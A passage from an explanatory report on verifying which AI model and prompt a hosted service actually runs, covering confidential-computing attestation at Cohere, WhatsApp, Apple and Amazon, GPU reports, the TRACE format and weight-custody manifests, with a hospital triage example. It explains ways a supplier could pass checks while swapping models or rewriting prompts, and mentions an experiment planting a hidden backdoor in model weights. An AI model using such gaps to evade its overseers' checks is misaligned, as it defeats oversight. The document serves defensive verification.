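|---|---|
| 4 | The unified kernel image, as part of the boot chain |
| 5 | The partition table |
| 8 | The settings that the machine receives at launch, including the policy on permitted programs |
| 9 | The initial file system and the command line, which carries the root hash of the read-only disk image |
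| 11 | Each part of the unified kernel image |

The AMD processor separately measures the Azure firmware that runs the virtual TPM. Without that measurement, the five values would come from unidentified software.

Neither document names the weights, a system prompt or filter rules. The measurements may still cover the weights, for example if the weights are inside a measured program package or if the measured program checks their hash before loading them, but not if the program accepts whatever files it finds on a disk. A customer should ask Cohere to point to the weights' hash in a published release.

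The customer's own software usually sends the prompt with each request. If the triage supplier built its assistant on Cohere's service, the prompt and the rule about coughing up blood would be on the supplier's server, and Cohere's attestation would not cover them.

Cohere publishes the reference values itself, so it could approve its own changes. To limit this problem, it signs every release and records it in a public transparency log. It also says that the code is open source and that anyone can rebuild the image and compare the measurements. The rebuild is the more valuable safeguard because it lets an outsider connect a hash to source code. But the documents do not mention anyone outside the company having done one, so a customer with a lot at stake should commission a rebuild.

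The check runs on the customer's side, in a small program called a proxy. On AMD machines, the proxy sends a nonce, examines the evidence, and encrypts requests only to a key that the evidence covers. If any check fails, it refuses to connect. On Intel machines, a verification service run by Intel sends the nonce instead and issues a token, valid for a few minutes, which the proxy then checks. Intel also offers proof that its verification service ran unmodified code, but that proof comes from Intel's SGX, so the customer still relies on Intel.

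Cohere's web app shows a green shield next to each protected model. The company warns that the shield is only informational, because nothing ties it to the customer's connection. A screenshot of the shield is therefore not evidence that the hospital's own connection reaches a protected model.

A fresh signature can cover measurements taken at a start-up weeks earlier, so frequent checks may not reflect the environment's current state, although Cohere says they do. On Intel machines, outdated platform firmware causes a warning, not a failure, so the customer has to decide whether to accept it. The documents also describe trusting any machine that passes the policy, with no step for enrolling particular processors, so the diversion attacks described earlier remain possible.

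### WhatsApp, Apple and Amazon

Of the four services, only WhatsApp's Private Processing is confirmed to measure prompts. Its transparency log also covers some model files, but the Trail of Bits audit found that some settings remain unmeasured.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. In the design that Apple announced in 2024, the user's device sends data only to servers that can attest that they are running software listed in a public log. Apple also promised to publish the image of every production release, so that researchers could inspect it and compare its hash with the log. It said it would release only part of the source code, so outsiders can check that a published image is the logged one but cannot rebuild the whole image from source.

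Amazon's attestable machine images are a tool for building a service rather than a finished AI service. A company builds an image, calculates the register values it should produce, and starts a virtual machine from it. NitroTPM, Amazon's virtual TPM, reports the actual values in a signed document, and Amazon's key-management service can withhold a decryption key unless the values match. If the triage supplier used this tool, most of what outsiders could verify would depend on the supplier's choices. The measurements would cover weights and prompts inside the image, but would cover a prompt downloaded later only if the program measured it.

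| Question | Cohere | WhatsApp | Apple | Amazon's tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured? | Firmware, kernel, disk image, inference program, graphics firmware and driver | The virtual machine, plus some files through the log | The server's software | The boot chain and the image |
| Weights? | Not stated | Some model files | ? | If the builder puts them in the image |
| Prompts and rules? | Not stated | Prompts yes, rules ? | ? | If the builder puts them in the image |
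| Who publishes the reference values? | Cohere | Meta, in Cloudflare's log | Apple, in a public log | The builder, if anyone |
| Can outsiders rebuild the image? | Yes, according to Cohere | ? | Not the whole image | Depends on the builder |
| Does the check run on the user's side? | Yes, in the proxy | Yes, in the app | Yes, on the device | Only if the builder passes on the evidence |

"Not stated" means Cohere's two attestation documents don't mention the point. A question mark indicates a point to settle with the company before relying on the service. The Apple and Amazon columns describe the designs as first announced, and either may have changed since.

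The second and third rows are the most useful to someone relying on a review, because a service can do well on all the others and still let its operator replace the model or rewrite the prompt.

### What a graphics processor can attest to

Suppliers of AI systems often present an attestation from an NVIDIA graphics processor, because the model runs on it. The processor signs a report about its own state. A verifier checks the signature and certificates, then compares the measurements with reference values signed by NVIDIA. Cohere uses NVIDIA's online verification service for these checks. The fields it shows customers are the hardware model, whether the processor started with secure boot, whether debugging is off, whether the firmware measurements matched, and the versions of the driver and the card's start-up firmware (VBIOS).

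None of these fields identifies the AI model, because the weights are loaded into the graphics processor's memory as ordinary data after start-up. If the triage supplier runs the reviewed 16-bit model on Monday and the 4-bit copy on Tuesday, on the same card with the same driver, the card's measurements will be the same on both days and both reports will pass.

The evidence about the model has to come from the main processor's side. A complete chain has four links:

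1. The main processor or TPM signs a measurement of the confidential virtual machine, including the loader.
2. The loader hashes the weights and records the result in a register.
3. Software in the virtual machine checks the graphics processor's report before using it.
4. The loader sends the weights that it has just hashed to that graphics processor over a protected connection.

Without the second link, the hardware is genuine but the model running on it is unknown. Without the third, the right weights might go to a card with altered firmware, which could read the letters or change the answers.

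The verifier also needs to link the two reports, or a supplier could pair a good report from one card with a virtual machine that uses another. It also needs a rule on versions, because a genuine old driver can match its own reference values and Cohere's documents describe the driver and VBIOS versions as informational. The hospital should ask whether the policy rejects drivers with known flaws.

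### Hosted models that offer no such evidence

Most companies that build on a large language model reach it through the developer's or a cloud provider's interface. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of governing AI models while they are in use, based on documentation from four vendors: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock. None of the four lets customers of its model interface verify that an answer came from a particular model running inside a trusted execution environment.

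The necessary technology already exists. Google rents out confidential virtual machines and has its own attestation service, but Vertex AI doesn't use them to serve Gemini or partner models. Amazon has Nitro Enclaves, but Bedrock doesn't offer protected inference through its interface. Anthropic and OpenAI do not document confidential inference. Ansari concludes that the obstacle is what vendors choose to offer, and estimates that they could comply with a legal requirement within two to three years.

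Even then, attestation would have limits. Ansari tested twenty mechanisms against twelve kinds of adversary, which differed in who they were and how capable they were. Attested inference was adequate against two, partly adequate against six and inadequate against one, and the remaining three did not apply to it. None of the mechanisms was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

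The paper is dated 10 September 2026, but its account of the vendors relies on documentation saved on 22 May. That account is good evidence for late May and weaker evidence for October, because any of the four vendors could have added attestation in between. The paper also leaves out Microsoft's version of OpenAI's service, on the grounds that the two largely overlap. A customer can check whether a vendor now offers attestation by looking in its current documentation for a way to send a nonce, a signed hardware report in reply, and published reference values. A security certification such as ISO 27001 covers how a company manages security, so it can't show which model answered a request.

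The finding doesn't extend to every model developer, since Cohere sells attested inference. Another of Ansari's ratings may not apply to Cohere either. Ansari found no vendor offering a hardware-backed certificate for each output and judged that this needs more research, but Cohere says that every response comes with an attestation certificate. That certificate may not be the kind Ansari meant, because it confirms the policy, the processors and the software, but Cohere does not say in its documents whether it includes a hash of the answer.

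Like the agent that called GPT-5.1 in the guardrail experiment, a triage assistant that used one of these interfaces could attest only to its own program.

### TRACE, a common format for the evidence

The services above each present their evidence differently, so a hospital with five AI suppliers might need five verifiers. In June 2026, OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing for AI, proposed a common format called TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence). The company lists AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute as founding collaborators (OPAQUE, 2026).

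A TRACE record is a signed statement in the EAT format. The sample in *TRACE v0.1*, a developer preview, has these main parts:

| Part of the record | Closest item in the triage manifest |
|---|---|
| Model provider, name, version and hash of the weights | h1, the weights |
| Hardware platform and measurement | The boot registers |
| Hash of the policy bundle, and whether the system enforces it | h9 and h10, if the bundle contains the rules and permissions |
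| Classification of the data, such as "confidential" | None |
| Hash of the record of tool calls, and their number | None, because these happen after the review |
| Origin of the software build | h5, the inference program |
| The verifier's result, such as "affirming" | None |

The sample has no separate part for the system prompt, the decoding settings or the test set. A supplier could put the prompt in the policy bundle, but a reader can't tell that from the bundle's hash alone. The hospital would have to obtain the bundle, check its hash and look inside. Similarly, the record gives only the number of tool calls and a hash, so the hospital would need the calls themselves to see what the assistant did.

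The sample describes an agent that uses one of Anthropic's Claude models, and it includes a hash of that model's weights. According to Ansari, Anthropic doesn't document confidential inference, so a company that uses the model through Anthropic's interface can't calculate that hash and could only copy one that someone else supplied. The sample's values are placeholders, so nobody has made a false claim, but it shows why it matters who measured each field, since a signature over the whole record makes a copied value look as reliable as a measured one.

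TRACE has a neutral host, but the hosting arrangements are unsettled. The Linux Foundation announced in August 2026 that it would host the specification. Under the first announcement, the Coalition for Secure AI would host the technical work, according to Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE*. The foundation then reissued its release as a correction, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* notes that the foundation and OPAQUE removed every mention of the coalition from their statements.

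The announcements offer little evidence about how TRACE performs. They report about 135,000 downloads of its software library in ten weeks, but automated build systems can download the same package many times a day, so this figure doesn't show how many organisations use it. OPAQUE's statement includes no deployment results. The published package includes a schema for checking that a record has the right fields in the right form, but the schema can't confirm that the weights hash matches the weights in use.

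### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE's second specification, the Weight Custody Manifest, protects model developers from their customers. For example, a bank that runs a developer's model on its own servers could copy the weights or run them without the agreed safeguards. Under the manifest, the weights arrive encrypted, and a key-release service sends the key only to an approved environment.

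The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes a manifest that identifies the weights and lists the required hardware evidence and the accepted measurements of the serving software. The model's developer and the custodian, which runs the key-release service, sign the manifest. The service sends a single-use nonce, checks the evidence, and encrypts the key so that only the environment that produced the evidence can read it. The environment must renew its permission at set intervals or stop and erase the key.

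This could help the triage hospital if the reviewer acted as custodian, because the reviewed weights would then run only with serving software that the reviewer had approved. But, as with a model key sealed in the TPM, the supplier could still run another model that needs no key. Approved software could also leak the weights if it has an export function.

A supplier might cite a perfect score on the public test suite, which has 91 checks in four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the checks test the protocol's logic with invented evidence. The certificates lead back to synthetic roots made for the test, not to AMD or Intel, and the suite skips cryptographic verification of graphics processors. The public demonstration runs the key-release service and the model's side in a single ordinary Python program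 with a placeholder key.

Imran Siddique, the OPAQUE executive who wrote the foundation's article, calls the 91 checks a self-test, not an independent certification. In his own run, the service released the placeholder key for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. Such a test is useful for finding programming errors, but a laptop without protected hardware could produce the same result.

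OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers. This is the company's own account, so a hospital should ask for a test on the machine that will run the assistant. OPAQUE also reports that two independent builds of its software kit gave identical output across 5,948 files, but that result covers only the kit, not anyone's model.

### Judging the claim "our triage assistant is hardware-attested"

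Suppose the supplier starts offering the triage assistant as a cloud service on Intel TDX and an H100. The supplier writes in its brochure that "our triage assistant is hardware-attested". As proof, it sends a picture of a green shield, an NVIDIA report in which every firmware measurement matches, and a certificate of 91 passed checks.

None of the three shows which assistant is running. The shield isn't tied to the hospital's connection, the NVIDIA report would be the same for any model, and the 91 checks never touched the supplier's hardware. The hospital should ask for something better:

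| Request | Answer that would sink the claim |
|---|---|
| A quote that answers the hospital's own nonce, with the event log | "We can send last month's report" |
| A list that matches each measurement to an entry in the reviewed manifest, h1 to h12 | "The prompt and rules load from our configuration service", with nothing measuring them |
| The place where the weights' hash appears, and the program that computes it | "The graphics processor attests to the model" |
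| Reference values signed by the reviewer | "Our build system approves each new version automatically" |
| A verifier that the hospital can run itself | "Our server does the check and tells you the result" |
| An explanation of how the evidence is tied to the connection that carries the letters | "The connection is encrypted" |
| The name of every outside model that receives a letter, with its attestation | "We call a leading model through its standard interface" |
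| Records of tests with an altered prompt, a replayed quote and a replaced model | "It has always passed" |

Refusing to publish source code is less serious as long as the reviewer tested the exact image that will run and can inspect the source confidentially.

The hospital should also ask where the weights came from. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Help Net Security, 2026) covers a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA advise checking a model's signature before testing its behaviour, and recording a missing signature as an open risk. The article also describes an experiment by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe that planted a hidden behaviour by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Three hundred test letters could easily miss such a behaviour. Comparing the weights with the original developer's signed hash would detect the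 change, provided it was made after signing.

Suppose the supplier now answers that the hospital can run its own verifier, that the evidence covers the secret that protects the connection, and that the reviewer has signed the reference values. The measured image includes the inference program, the program that fetches blood tests, the decoding settings, and a list of hashes. The inference program checks the weights, adapter, tokenizer and chat template against these hashes before loading them. But the environment variables, system prompt, rules, tool list and guideline index come from a configuration service, so that engineers can update them without a restart.

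These answers cover seven of the manifest's twelve entries. The evidence for those seven is good, and much better than most suppliers of hosted models could offer today. It still doesn't support the brochure's claims, because an engineer could use the configuration service to delete the line about coughing up blood, and the hospital's verifier would keep returning an affirming result.

I would reject the claim as worded and accept only that the hospital can verify that the reviewed model and inference program started on genuine protected hardware. The supplier could justify the broader claim by having a measured loader fetch and hash the other five items and having the reviewer sign each approved version. Before accepting that claim, the hospital should repeat the one-word prompt test on a copy of the service, using its own verifier. If the result is still affirming, the hardware is not attesting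 to the assistant that the reviewer approved.
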